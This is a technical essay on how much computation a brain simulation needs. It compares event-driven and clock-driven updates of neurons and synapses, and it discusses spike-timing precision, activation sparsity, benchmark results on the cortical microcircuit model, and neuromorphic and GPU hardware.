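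The steps can be much longer than a millisecond, though. Benna and Fusi measure time by the rate at which new memories arrive. If one arrives per second, the first variable changes over about 8 seconds and the tenth over about 24 days. One step per second would be enough, and even with the random rounding, it should take only a few hundred FLOPs per synapse per second. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) suggests that the slowest variables could act over years and might have only two levels, so they would rarely change. It also suggests that neural activity, such as the replay of earlier firing patterns, could carry information from one variable to the next, in which case spikes would trigger the exchange.

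Experiments show that synaptic changes become permanent in several phases, which fits the general idea of fast and slow variables, but they don't show that most synapses in the human brain have a chain like this one.

### Transmission without spikes

Brette and colleagues take the minimum work for a good simulation to be proportional to the number of synaptic events. They add that the minimum can be much higher if neurons also interact without spikes.

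Gap junctions are the main example of synapses that need computing between spikes. They are channels that connect two neurons directly, so current flows between the neurons whenever their voltages differ. Because this current can flow without a spike, the program has to compare the two voltages at every step for each junction.

In the adult cortex, gap junctions mostly connect inhibitory neurons, which are a minority. If a fifth of the brain's neurons had 20 gap-junction partners each, there would be 2 × 10¹¹ junctions. This is probably an overestimate, because most of the brain's neurons are excitatory granule cells in the cerebellum. At four FLOPs per junction per 1 ms step, they would take 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is similar to the number of synaptic events per second in many estimates, so including gap junctions could double a low event-driven total but not raise it a thousandfold.

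Graded synapses release their chemical messenger continuously, in amounts that depend on the sending cell's voltage. The best-known ones in humans are in the retina, where the light-sensitive cells don't fire spikes. Two retinas have about 2 × 10⁸ of these cells. Even with 100 graded synapses per cell and one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, they would add only 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Graded transmission would matter much more if it were widespread among ordinary cortical synapses.

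### How much of the gap comes back

At a firing rate of 1 Hz and a time step of 1 ms, counting an update for every synapse at every step gives a thousand updates per synaptic event. The processes above require far fewer when synapses can share updates or when updating stops soon after a spike. The table gives the number of updates per synaptic event in each case.

| What the program updates at each step | 1,000 synapses per neuron | 10,000 synapses per neuron |
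|---|---|---|
| One variable per neuron | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ten dendritic branches per neuron | 10 | 1 |
| A hundred dendritic branches per neuron | 100 | 10 |
| Each synapse for 100 ms after a spike | 100 | 100 |
| Every synapse all the time | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Decaying currents and most voltage-based learning belong in the first row, so they restore almost none of the gap. NMDA receptors could restore a factor of up to about a hundred, depending on how many branches a model has to treat separately. Local calcium could also restore a factor of about a hundred if each synapse needs its own calculation while its channels are open. Using 0.1 ms steps would make every number in the table ten times larger, but these processes would still restore the same share of the gap.

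To restore all of it, a process would have to run in nearly every synapse all the time, change within milliseconds, affect what the neuron does, and depend on the synapse's own state in a way that no formula or shared calculation could capture. None of the processes here meets all four conditions. One of the roughly 200 chemical species that Sandberg and Bostrom count might meet them, but most of the chemistry of memory is too slow.

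## How often must a neuron's state be computed?

Most synapses need updating only when a spike arrives, so in a mixed count the main work still done at every time step is updating the neurons. A program can make neuron updates event-driven too, but whether this saves computation depends on how much input each neuron receives.

### A queue of future spikes

A fully event-driven simulation jumps from one spike to the next. In the general method that Brette and colleagues describe, the program keeps a queue of each neuron's next spike, in order of time. Each entry is a prediction of when that neuron will fire if it receives no more input. The program repeats four steps:

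1. It takes the earliest spike out of the queue.
2. It resets the neuron that fired, predicts that neuron's next spike and puts the prediction in the queue.
3. For each neuron that receives the spike, it calculates the current membrane potential from the last stored value and the time since then, and adds the synaptic weight.
4. It predicts when each of those neurons will now reach threshold, and moves its entry in the queue.

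Only the earliest spike in the queue is certain, because it can advance, delay or cancel the others.

For example, suppose a steady input pushes a neuron's potential from 0 towards 1.2 with a time constant of 20 ms, and the threshold is 1. Just after a reset, the program predicts a spike in 35.8 ms. After 10 ms the potential has reached 0.47, and an arriving spike raises it by 0.1 to 0.57. The neuron now needs another 22.9 ms to reach threshold, so the program moves the neuron's entry from 35.8 to 32.9 ms after the reset. An inhibitory spike of the same size would have moved it to 38.4 ms. The program does no work on this neuron between spikes.

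Transmission delays add a second kind of entry to the queue, for spikes that have left one neuron but not yet reached the next. They also make more of the queue certain, because if every spike takes at least 1 ms to arrive, no spike can affect another that is due less than 1 ms after it.

A spike that reaches K neurons requires about K updates, K predictions and K changes to the queue. The cost of one simulated second is therefore

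N × r × K × (c_u + c_s + c_q)

where N is the number of neurons, r is the average firing rate, c_u is the cost of updating a neuron, c_s is the cost of predicting its next spike and c_q is the cost of changing the queue. The time step has disappeared, and the total grows with the number of synaptic events. But, as Brette and colleagues point out, each event now takes more work than the single addition in a clock-driven program.

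### Which neuron models allow it

The method needs a closed-form update for the whole neuron. If the neuron can fire some time after an input arrives, the method also needs a way to calculate when. The leaky integrate-and-fire model and several extensions of it qualify. The Hodgkin-Huxley model doesn't, because its equations have no explicit solution. In 2007, Brette and colleagues also listed Izhikevich's model and AdEx among the models that still lacked a suitable algorithm.

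Random noise inside the neuron complicates event-driven simulation even for simple models, because no formula gives the distribution of times to the next spike. A program can look the times up in a precalculated table, but only for models with one or two variables. Random spikes from outside the neuron are easy to handle, because the program adds them to the queue.

For Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, Lytton and Hines (2005) developed a compromise in which each neuron has its own time step, which shrinks as the neuron approaches threshold. If a neuron fires once a second and needs 0.1 ms steps for 5 ms around the spike but only 1 ms steps otherwise, it takes 1,045 steps per second instead of 10,000. The neuron can't take 1 ms steps, though, if input keeps arriving in the middle of them.

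### When inputs arrive faster than the clock ticks

A neuron with thousands of synapses receives spikes often, even though each synapse rarely does. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues calculate that a neuron with 10,000 inputs, each firing at about 3 Hz, receives a spike roughly every 0.03 ms, or 30,000 spikes per second. A program that updates the neuron whenever a spike arrives therefore does 30 times as many updates as one with a 1 ms clock, and three times as many as one with a 0.1 ms clock.

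With 1,000 inputs at 0.1 Hz, the neuron receives 100 spikes per second, or one every 10 ms. The event-driven program then does a tenth as many updates as a program with a 1 ms clock.

| Inputs per neuron | Rate of each input | Time between inputs | Event-driven updates per second | Compared with a 1 ms clock | Compared with a 0.1 ms clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 Hz | 10 ms | 100 | 10 times fewer | 100 times fewer |
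| 1,000 | 1 Hz | 1 ms | 1,000 | Equal | 10 times fewer |
| 10,000 | 1 Hz | 0.1 ms | 10,000 | 10 times more | Equal |
| 10,000 | 3 Hz | 0.03 ms | 30,000 | 30 times more | 3 times more |

*Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* (Morrison, Straube and colleagues, 2007) works through the third case for a network of 100,000 neurons. With a 0.1 ms clock, both methods need 10⁹ neuron updates per second. The clock-driven program is then faster because it has no events to schedule.

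The event-driven method compares less well when we count FLOPs. With a fixed step, the decay factor e^(−Δt/τ) is the same at every step, so the program calculates it once and reuses it. With irregular gaps between inputs, each update requires a new exponential, and predicting the next spike requires a logarithm. If each of these takes ten FLOPs, an event takes about 30 FLOPs for the neuron in the example above. A clock-driven integrate-and-fire neuron takes 5 FLOPs per step, plus one for each arriving spike.

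With 1,000 inputs at 0.1 Hz, the event-driven neuron takes 3,000 FLOPs per second and the clock-driven one takes 5,100. Ten times fewer updates therefore reduce the FLOPs only by a factor of 1.7. With 10,000 inputs at 3 Hz, the event-driven neuron takes 900,000 FLOPs per second and the clock-driven one takes 35,000. The two take equal FLOPs at about 170 input spikes per second with a 1 ms clock, and at about 1,700 with a 0.1 ms clock.

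Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second implies that an average neuron receives 100 to 10,000 input spikes per second. Most of that range is above the break-even point for a 1 ms clock, so for typical neurons, switching to event-driven updates is more likely to increase the arithmetic than reduce it.

The cerebellum's granule cells, which make up most of the brain's neurons, have far fewer inputs than the average neuron, only about four each. If those inputs fire at 10 Hz, a granule cell receives 40 spikes per second, and the event-driven method takes 1,200 FLOPs per second instead of the roughly 5,000 needed with a 1 ms clock. If four-fifths of neurons are granule cells, using events for them and the clock for the rest would cut the neuron arithmetic by about 60%.

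A program can combine event-driven and clock-driven updates. *Introducing numerical bounds to improve event-based neural network simulation* (Cessac, Rochel and Viéville, 2008) describes an event queue in which a neuron's entry is either the time of its next spike or a time before which it can't fire. In the second case, the program checks the neuron again at that time. If the entry is always the next clock tick, the neuron is clock-driven.

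The same method reduces the number of predictions needed for neurons with many inputs. If an inhibitory spike arrives, or the neuron is far below threshold, the old bound still holds and the program doesn't need to compute a new one. The program must still account for each input, so a neuron that receives many spikes requires a lot of computation.

### How fine must the clock be?

If most neurons must be updated at fixed time steps, the computation they require depends on the length of the step. Part of the error in a clock-driven simulation comes from solving the neuron's equations approximately. Rotter and Diesmann (1999), in *Exact digital simulation of time-invariant linear systems with applications to neuronal modeling*, eliminated this error for models whose equations are linear below threshold. Their method multiplies the neuron's variables by fixed factors at each step, which gives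 exact values at every tick, however long the step. In tests on integrate-and-fire neurons, it had smaller errors in membrane potential and spike timing than the general-purpose methods they compared it with.

Errors remain because the program rounds each spike time up to the next time step. With 1 ms steps, a neuron that reaches threshold at 3.2 ms fires at 4 ms. The program can also miss a spike if the potential rises above threshold and falls back within one step.

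Rounding spike times to time steps matters most in networks that tend to synchronise. Neurons that should fire at slightly different moments within a step instead fire together, which can create artificial synchrony. This is why Hansel and colleagues needed steps as short as 0.001 ms. The error shrinks only in proportion to the step, so making spike times ten times as accurate takes ten times as many steps.

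These short steps suppress an error that the clock introduced. They don't represent anything that fine in the brain, since Cessac and colleagues put the precision of biological spike times at about 0.1 ms, a hundred times coarser than the steps.

Brette and colleagues compared event-driven simulations with clock-driven ones using time steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 ms. In a network of 225 neurons, the choice of method could delay, remove or add moments when most neurons fired together. Broad statistics such as the average firing rate changed little.

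Learning rules that depend on spike order are more sensitive to the time step. Suppose three spikes reach a neuron within one step and the first two are enough to make it fire. With exact times, STDP strengthens the first two synapses and weakens the third, whose spike came too late. If the times are rounded to the step, all three spikes seem to have caused the firing, so STDP strengthens all three synapses. Brette and colleagues simulated a neuron with 1,000 such synapses and found that the precision of the simulation could determine whether a synapse grew stronger or weaker. This difference in learned weights doesn't show that a network would do a task any worse.

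### Exact spike times in coarse steps

A program can compute spike times accurately without short time steps. *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons* describes a conflict between the field's two goals, handling a realistic number of input spikes and detecting threshold crossings accurately. Morrison and colleagues reconcile them by combining Rotter and Diesmann's exact updates with interpolation, which Hansel and colleagues had used to fix the synchrony problem.

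Suppose a neuron's potential is 0.9 at the start of a 1 ms step and 1.1 at the end. A straight line between the two values crosses the threshold of 1 after 0.5 ms. The program still sends the spike at the end of the step but attaches the estimated time, which the receiving neuron uses to calculate the spike's effect. The method works as long as the step is no longer than the shortest transmission delay.

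In Morrison and colleagues' tests, halving the time step halved the timing error without interpolation, but cut it to about a quarter with linear interpolation and to a sixteenth with cubic interpolation. Interpolating with curves added almost nothing to the run time of a network. Interpolation worked only when the program also handled incoming spikes at their exact times.

A simulation can handle the spikes that arrive within a time step in at least two ways. One is to sort the spikes and advance the neuron from each to the next, which works for almost any neuron model. The other is for linear models, in which the order of inputs doesn't matter. It calculates the effect each spike will have at the end of the step and adds these effects together, without sorting the spikes.

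The summing and sorting methods both take more work per spike than rounding does. Morrison and colleagues measured this in a network of 12,800 neurons with 15.6 million synapses, using steps of 0.125 ms. For each additional 1,000 input spikes per second per neuron, one simulated second took 0.3 seconds longer to compute with rounding, 0.8 seconds longer with the summing method and 1.3 seconds longer with the sorting method.

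Longer steps can more than make up for this. When each neuron received about 16,000 spikes per second, rounding was faster if a timing error above 0.023 ms was acceptable. If the error had to be smaller, the summing method was faster because it reached the same accuracy with much longer steps. The error at which the two methods were equally fast was roughly inversely proportional to the input rate.

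Morrison and colleagues also repeated Hansel's synchrony test with 128 neurons, each connected to all the others. With rounding, the network's synchrony was considerably wrong even at steps of 0.03 ms, while the summing method was accurate at 0.25 ms. Steps of 0.25 ms require 250 times fewer neuron updates than steps of 0.001 ms, so the synchrony results are a poor reason to assume a million updates per neuron per second in a brain estimate.

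Many networks don't need this accuracy. The larger network in these tests is chaotic, so rounding the last digit of a number differently soon leads to completely different spikes. Morrison and colleagues call it "pointless" to use very small steps for such a network, provided that its large-scale behaviour stays the same. Their rule of thumb is to time spikes ten times as accurately as the phenomenon of interest, which means to within 1 ms for activity that changes over 10 ms.

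### Calculating a whole window at once

According to Carlsmith, Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that a program might not need to decide at every time step whether a neuron fires. It could accumulate the neuron's inputs over several steps, then calculate which spikes the neuron would have produced in that window. Sarpeshkar goes further and counts a firing decision only when a neuron fires.

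Transmission delays limit how long the window can be. With a 1 ms delay and a 10 ms window, a spike at 2 ms reaches another neuron at 3 ms. That neuron might fire at once, and its spike would arrive back at 4 ms, still inside the window. The program would have to ignore this feedback or recalculate the window. If the window is no longer than the shortest delay, every neuron's input for the window is already fixed when the calculation starts. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues say that outside local cortical networks, delays are often about ten times the usual 0.1 ms step, which would allow windows of around 1 ms.

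Batching must also reduce the calculation itself, which it would not do if the program still processed the inputs in a window one by one. The program could first test whether the neuron can fire, by adding all the excitatory input in the window to the starting potential and ignoring inhibition and decay. If the sum is below threshold, the neuron does not fire and one update covers the whole window.

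A neuron that fires once a second is silent in 99 out of 100 windows of 10 ms. If the test identified every silent window, and the program used one update for each of those and ten 1 ms steps for the rest, it would average 1.09 updates per window instead of 10.

The test would clear far fewer windows for a busy neuron, because inhibition normally cancels much of the excitation. In Morrison and colleagues' large network, the excitatory spikes and steady current in 10 ms would raise the potential by about 31 mV if nothing opposed them. The threshold is only 20 mV above the reset value, so the test would almost never clear a 10 ms window. The rise in 1 ms is about 3 mV, so the test would clear most 1 ms windows, but using windows that short saves no computation compared with a 1 ms clock.

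Christiano's proposal could therefore cut computation nearly tenfold for neurons with little input and long delays. For neurons with thousands of active inputs, it needs a way to calculate the output spikes with less computation, and he didn't specify one.

### Spike times or firing rates

How precise a neuron's output has to be depends partly on what other neurons respond to. If they respond only to its average firing rate, a program could compute that rate every 10 ms or so and leave out individual spikes, but if they respond to the exact timing of its spikes, the program has to preserve that timing. Romain Brette called the question of rate versus timing contentious and "still unsettled" in a 2015 review that Carlsmith quotes.

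Some of the best evidence for rates comes from devices that use them successfully. Hochberg and colleagues reported in 2012 that two people with paralysis had controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in the motor cortex. The software counted threshold crossings in the electrode signals in windows of 100 ms for one person and 20 ms for the other. Rates evidently carry enough information to guide a robotic arm. But people move their own arms far more skilfully, and the experiment can't show whether precise timing contributes to that skill.

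The 10 ms step in Carlsmith's lowest budget for firing decisions comes from a model of the retina by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019). The model, a three-layer artificial network, predicted the firing of salamander retinal cells with a correlation above 0.7, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the cells' own responses. However, Gollisch and Meister (2008) found that salamander retinal cells can signal visual patterns through the relative timing of their spikes. A good correlation at 10 ms can't rule out that the rest of the brain uses finer timing differences that the model loses.

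Sound localisation depends more clearly on precise timing. Barn owls find the direction of a sound from spikes timed to a fraction of a millisecond, and a model that averages spikes over 10 ms could not do the same.

Many neuroscientists favour firing rates over spike timing because a neuron's spikes vary when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. If the rate varies less than the timing, it looks like the better signal. Brette replies that the spikes may vary because the neuron, or the rest of the brain, is in a different state each time. An experimenter who can't observe that state will mistake its effects for random noise.

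Adding or removing spikes in a simulation avoids this problem, because everything else stays the same. Izhikevich and Edelman (2007) changed one spike among millions in a large simulated network, and within half a second the network's firing had completely reorganised. Real brains keep working even though noise constantly shifts their spikes. Carlsmith takes this as plausible evidence against very precise timing.

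The argument depends on a network being able to lose its exact spike pattern and still perform its task, and a recent experiment provides some evidence that this is possible. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues (2025) added a single spike to a network that was learning to classify evidence. The spike pattern diverged from that of the original run, but the difference in the network's error stayed small. The network gave its answers through the membrane potentials of its output neurons, which smooth out individual spikes, so the result may not hold for a circuit that depends on precise timing.

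Eliasmith's number-recognising networks, which use 1 ms steps, are also evidence that many tasks don't require finer timing. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all. That seems right, although the direct evidence comes mostly from studies of the senses and movement, where researchers can tell what the neurons are doing.

The dispute affects the number of neuron updates less than it might seem to. If only firing rates matter, 100 updates per second may be enough. If precise spike timing matters, a simulation can use steps of 0.25 to 1 ms, or 1,000 to 4,000 updates per second, and interpolate spike times between them, as long as the neuron model stays accurate at those steps. It could also use shorter steps only for the circuits that need them. If 1% of neurons had 0.01 ms steps and the rest had 1 ms steps, the total number of updates would be about twice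 what it would be with 1 ms steps for every neuron.

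## What skipping silence saves on real machines

Leaving silent synapses out of an operation count adds no operations, but a computer has to identify them before it can skip them. On hardware built for regular arithmetic, that can take longer than adding the zeros they contribute.

### Zeros in a matrix multiplication

A layer of an artificial neural network multiplies a matrix of weights by a vector of activations, the outputs of the previous layer's units. Each activation multiplies one column of the matrix, so if an activation is zero, its column adds nothing to the result. A graphics processor (GPU) normally computes the column anyway. It reads weights from memory in long contiguous blocks and passes them to thousands of arithmetic units that work in lockstep, so a unit that skips its multiplication usually waits for the others to finish.

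Processing many inputs at once makes skipping harder. The processor reads each column once and uses it for the whole batch, so it can skip the column only if the activation is zero for every input. If 90% of activations are zero, independently for each input, the processor can skip 90% of the columns for a single input but only about 3% for a batch of 32, because 0.9³² is about 0.03. If 99% of activations are zero, it can still skip about 72% for a batch of 32.

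### Zeros in language models

The number of zeros depends on the activation function. ReLU turns every negative number into an exact zero, and some language models still use it or its square. *BitSparse* (2026) measures the fraction of zeros in the feed-forward layers of one such model, Nemotron-H, by running it on ordinary web text. Squaring a very small number can round it to zero, so the fraction may be slightly higher after squaring.

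Most current language models use smoother activation functions that rarely produce an exact zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that methods relying on exact zeros don't carry over directly to these models. A program can drop the smallest activations instead, but this changes the output, so someone has to test how much the model can tolerate. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the potential for skipping grows with model size. In a simple spiking model, skipping silent synapses doesn't change the output, because they contribute exactly zero.

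Skipping zeros saves time when there are enough of them. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models with fewer than 30 non-zero activations per layer on average. In a layer of 4,000 units, 30 non-zeros would mean that 99.25% of activations were zero, and skipping those zeros would reduce the multiplications that use the layer's activations 133-fold. Layers with fewer non-zeros sped up more, with a correlation of about −0.996 between a layer's average number of non-zeros and its measured speed-up.

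A whole model speeds up less than its sparse layers do, because the rest of the model takes as long as before. If the sparse layers took two-thirds of the original running time, cutting their time to zero would make the model only three times as fast.

### The cortical microcircuit

Brain simulators have a common benchmark. In 2014, Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the cortex below one square millimetre of surface, with 77,169 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 3 × 10⁸ synapses. The neurons fire at 3.2 Hz on average, and the standard time step is 0.1 ms. One simulated second therefore contains:

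| Quantity | Number per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Synaptic events | 9.6 × 10⁸ |
| Neuron updates | 7.7 × 10⁸ |
| Synapse updates, if the program updated every synapse at every step | 3 × 10¹² |

The time-stepped count for synapses is about 3,100 times the event-driven one. The digital simulators that hold the speed records use the mixed rule, so they do the work in the first two rows and skip the third.

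*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how the results have improved since 2018. The table below combines its figures with a newer record from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026). GeNN, like NEST, is a general-purpose simulator. SpiNNaker consists of many small, low-power processors, and neuroAIx uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure.

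| System | Year | Speed relative to real time | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 12 CPU nodes | 2018 | 0.4 | 9,900 nJ |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 0.05 | 4,400 nJ |
| SpiNNaker, improved software | 2019 | 1 | 600 nJ |
| NEST, one CPU node | 2022 | 1.5 | 330 nJ |
| GeNN, one GPU | 2023 | 3.7 | 74 nJ |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 20 | 48 nJ |
| Four Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 22.7 | 13 nJ (chips only) |

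The single-node CPU result is good evidence that skipping silent synapses saves time. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, simulated one second of the model's activity in 0.67 seconds on one computer with 128 cores. NEST stores each weight as an 8-byte number, so the weights alone take up 2.4 GB, and reading them all at each of the 10,000 steps would move 24 terabytes. Such a computer reads memory at roughly 0.4 terabytes per second, so this would take about a minute. Skipping silent synapses therefore makes the simulation at least 90 times faster than a program that read every weight at every step.

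The benchmark is an easy case for event-driven counting because its synapses never learn. Simulations of it are also checked only against statistics, such as the neurons' firing rates, how irregular their spikes are and how correlated their firing is. Senk and colleagues report that the measured correlations stay the same if every weight is replaced by the average for its group of neurons. A mathematical theory of average activity can predict the main population statistics without simulating individual neurons, so even an event-driven count includes more work than is needed to match these statistics. The results show that computers can skip silent synapses, but not how much computation the cortex needs for a task.

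### Where the running time goes

By operation count, the neurons in this model take more arithmetic than the synapses. The neuron updates take 3.9 × 10⁹ FLOPs per simulated second, at the 5 FLOPs per step that Bossard and colleagues use for an integrate-and-fire neuron. The synaptic events take 9.6 × 10⁸, at one addition each.

The running time shows the opposite pattern. In Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation, spike delivery takes the most time of any phase and neuron updates take the least. To deliver a spike, the program looks up the synapses of the neuron that fired, reads each one's weight, delay and target, and adds the weight to the target's input. The targets are scattered across memory, so a single addition can require several reads from locations the processor can't predict. Neuron updates are much more regular, since the program goes through the neurons in order and can process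 several at once.

In larger networks, the time for spike delivery doesn't depend only on the number of operations. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) reports tests in which the network grew with the computer, so that each process (a separately running part of the program) always had the same number of neurons. From 2 to 512 processes, the time for neuron updates stayed the same, but the time for spike delivery almost quadrupled. With a fixed number of synapses per neuron, each process would still handle about the same number of synaptic events. But each neuron's targets are spread across more processes, so each process has to look up more spikes to find the same number of synapses.

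Better software has reduced the time spent delivering spikes. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) compares two versions of NEST. On a large random network, delivery time fell by 45% and total running time by 26%. If nothing else changed, delivery must have taken about 58% of the running time in the older version. For the microcircuit, delivery time also fell by 45%, the time spent collecting spikes into messages fell by 76%, and total running time fell by 60%.

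When a simulation uses many computers, sending messages between them can take longer than either kind of update. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) found that communication dominated the microcircuit's running time across several nodes and grew as the developers added more nodes. Schöfmann and colleagues saw the same problem when they went from four chips to eight, which slowed their simulation from 22.7 times real-time speed to 15.6 times at best.

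A GPU has to start several small programs at every time step, even if no neuron fires. Senk and colleagues cite a minimum of 2.5 microseconds for each start. GeNN starts four per step for the microcircuit, which takes at least 10 microseconds for every 0.1 ms of simulated time. This alone limits the simulation to about ten times real time.

### Hundreds of clock cycles for one addition

The published speeds also show how much processor time one synaptic event takes. The table below gives the number of cores times their clock speed, divided by the number of events processed per second. The CPU node's clock speed is assumed to be 2 to 3 GHz.

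| Simulation | Cores | Events per second of running time | Core clock cycles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paolucci and colleagues, with learning | 128 | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 1,000 |
| Kurth and colleagues, CPU node | 128 | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 180 to 270 |
| Schöfmann and colleagues, four IPUs | 5,888 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 500 |

These figures include everything else the cores do, such as updating neurons and waiting. For the microcircuit, the arithmetic comes to about 5 FLOPs per event, four of them for the neurons. A modern core can do at least one FLOP per cycle and often many more, so the programs use at most 1 to 3% of the available cycles for this arithmetic.

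The bookkeeping for events doesn't have to take many operations. In 2008, Cessac and colleagues built an event queue that needed fewer than 5 machine operations to retrieve an event and fewer than 10 to update one. They put the total at about 10 to 50 operations per spike. The total grows with the number of connections, so a spike that reaches thousands of synapses would take thousands of operations, but only a few per synapse. Most of the hundreds of cycles in the table must therefore be time the processor spends waiting for memory, messages or other cores.

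Kurth and colleagues found direct signs that their simulation was being slowed by waiting for memory. Each core has a small, fast memory called a cache, so using more cores makes more cache available. Going from 32 to 64 cores made the simulation more than twice as fast. Doubling the arithmetic units could at most have doubled the speed, but keeping more of the data in cache could explain the rest. When they spread 64 parts of the program over the whole machine to give each one more cache, the share of reads that missed the cache fell from 43% to 25%.

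A brain model with an event-driven total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may need a computer with a higher advertised peak to run in real time. If the program achieved 1% of the peak, for example, it would need a machine with a peak of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The estimate of what the model requires would still be correct, but it would be a poor guide to which existing computers are fast enough.

### How much of the factor remains

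The IPU result allows a rough comparison between skipping synapses and reading them all on a machine with very fast memory. An IPU is a machine-learning chip with 1,472 cores, each with 624 KiB of its own memory. The four chips hold about 51,000 synapses per core, and each synapse takes 7 bytes. The memory is 8 bytes wide, so a core could read about one synapse per clock cycle. A program that read every synapse at every time step would need at least 51,000 cycles per step. Schöfmann and colleagues' program takes about 8,200 cycles for a complete step, including neuron updates and communication.

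By this estimate, skipping silence cuts the time by a factor of about six, although the number of synapses to process falls by a factor of 3,100. The comparison favours the time-stepped program because it assumes that memory reads are never delayed and that the other work takes no time. However, some of the memory can deliver 16 bytes at once, which could halve the time to read everything.

Idle cores account for part of the difference. Each core runs six threads, or separate streams of instructions. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the average thread has 2.7 active synapses per time step, while the busiest has about 18. No core can start the next phase until the slowest one finishes. In a time-stepped program, each thread would have nearly the same amount of work at every step.

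Carlsmith would probably call this an engineering problem, and the benchmark results support that view. SpiNNaker became 20 times faster between 2018 and 2019, with better software on the same type of chip. Energy per event has fallen by two orders of magnitude across all the systems, though much of that came from newer chips. But some of the extra work may be hard to remove, because any machine that stores synapses in one place and computes in another has to move the data, and spikes will keep arriving unevenly.

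### Energy per synaptic event

Energy per synaptic event is a machine's total energy use divided by the number of events. It includes neuron updates, communication and idle power, so it doesn't show how much energy one more event would take. Kurth and colleagues' computer drew about 200 watts when idle, and running the simulation on all 128 cores added 330 watts. If the neurons fired a tenth as often, the computer would still draw the idle power and update every neuron 10,000 times a second, so energy per event would go up even though the simulation used less energy in total.

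The most recent values are also hard to compare because teams measure different parts of the hardware. Senk and colleagues recommend measuring power at the wall socket, but Schöfmann and colleagues' 13 nJ per event covers only the four chips. The difference between that figure and neuroAIx's 48 nJ is therefore partly due to what each team measured. Schöfmann and colleagues also cite a 2024 simulation on a single FPGA that used 21 nJ per event, or an estimated 9 nJ for the chip alone. Even at 10 nJ, an event takes at least 13,000 times as much energy as the 19 to 760 femtojoules that Senk and colleagues cite for the brain.

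### Clocks and events on neuromorphic chips

Most digital neuromorphic chips, which are designed to run spiking networks, combine event-driven and time-stepped processing, though people often call them event-driven. IBM's TrueNorth updates its neurons once per 1 ms tick. Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2 have no fixed tick, but all their cores finish each time step before any core starts the next. In all three chips, spikes travel as messages, and the chip looks up synapses only when a message arrives. Schöfmann and colleagues note that TrueNorth and the first Loihi restrict the precision of the weights, the delays and the neuron models, which makes it harder to run a model designed for another machine.

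The division between clocked and event-driven work is especially clear on SpiNNaker. Its designers intended it for 1 ms steps, but the microcircuit model needs 0.1 ms steps, so at first it ran the model 20 times slower than real time. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) describes a version that completed every 0.1 ms step in 0.1 ms. Some cores handled synapses and others did the remaining work, and only the load on the synapse cores varied during the simulation. To stay in real time, those cores have to be fast enough for the busiest moments, so they are partly idle the rest of the time. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker 2, which uses much newer chip technology, to be about ten times more energy-efficient.

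None of the three counting rules fits BrainScaleS, because each neuron is an analogue circuit whose voltage changes continuously, much as a real neuron's does, and the system performs no arithmetic for it. BrainScaleS runs 10,000 times faster than biology and uses at most 12 nJ per synaptic event. It has 43 million synapses available and the full microcircuit has 300 million, so only a scaled-down version fits.

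### Spiking and conventional networks

Claims that spiking networks save energy on ordinary machine-learning tasks, such as classifying images, often come from calculations rather than measurements. *Multiplication-Free Parallelizable Spiking Neurons with Efficient Spatio-Temporal Dynamics* (2025) estimates energy by multiplying the number of each kind of operation by the energy that operation uses. Its estimate for synapses depends on the firing rate. For a neuron, its formula gives a maximum of 0.515T² + 1.415T picojoules, where T is the number of time steps, or 573 picojoules for 32 steps and 2,200 for 64. This formula doesn't include the firing rate, so silence doesn't reduce the neuron's part of the estimate.

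Whether a spiking network saves energy at its synapses depends on how many spikes it needs per input. A conventional network uses each connection once per input. It fetches the weight from memory, multiplies it by the activation and adds the result. A spiking network fetches the weight and adds it every time a spike arrives. The two use the same energy when the number of spikes per connection is

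s = (F + M) / (F + A)

where F is the energy to fetch a weight, M is the energy for a multiplication and addition, and A is the energy for an addition alone.

Suppose M is five times A. If fetching a weight took no energy, the spiking network would save energy as long as each connection carried fewer than five spikes per input. If fetching a weight takes 20 times as much energy as an addition, the limit falls to 25/21, or about 1.2 spikes. Updating the spiking neurons at every time step lowers the limit further.

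The conventional network can also skip zeros. If 90% of its activations are zero and it skips them without any overhead, the limit falls to about 0.12 spikes per connection. The spiking network then has an advantage only if most of its connections carry no spike for a typical input. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a comparison that counts only arithmetic tends to favour spiking networks.

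This calculation doesn't apply to the choice between counting rules for the brain, because both rules describe the same spiking model. But it does suggest that imitating the brain's spikes isn't necessarily the most efficient way for a computer to do the brain's tasks.

### The largest simulations

The largest simulations show that computers can hold and run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but many run so slowly that their speed is weak evidence about skipping. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, which took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second on 82,944 nodes. If the program had updated every synapse every 0.1 ms, each node would have made about 540 million updates per second. An ordinary processor of the time could do billions of operations per second, so a time-stepped program might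 have run at a similar speed. The microcircuit is better evidence because computers run it too fast to be reading every synapse at every step.

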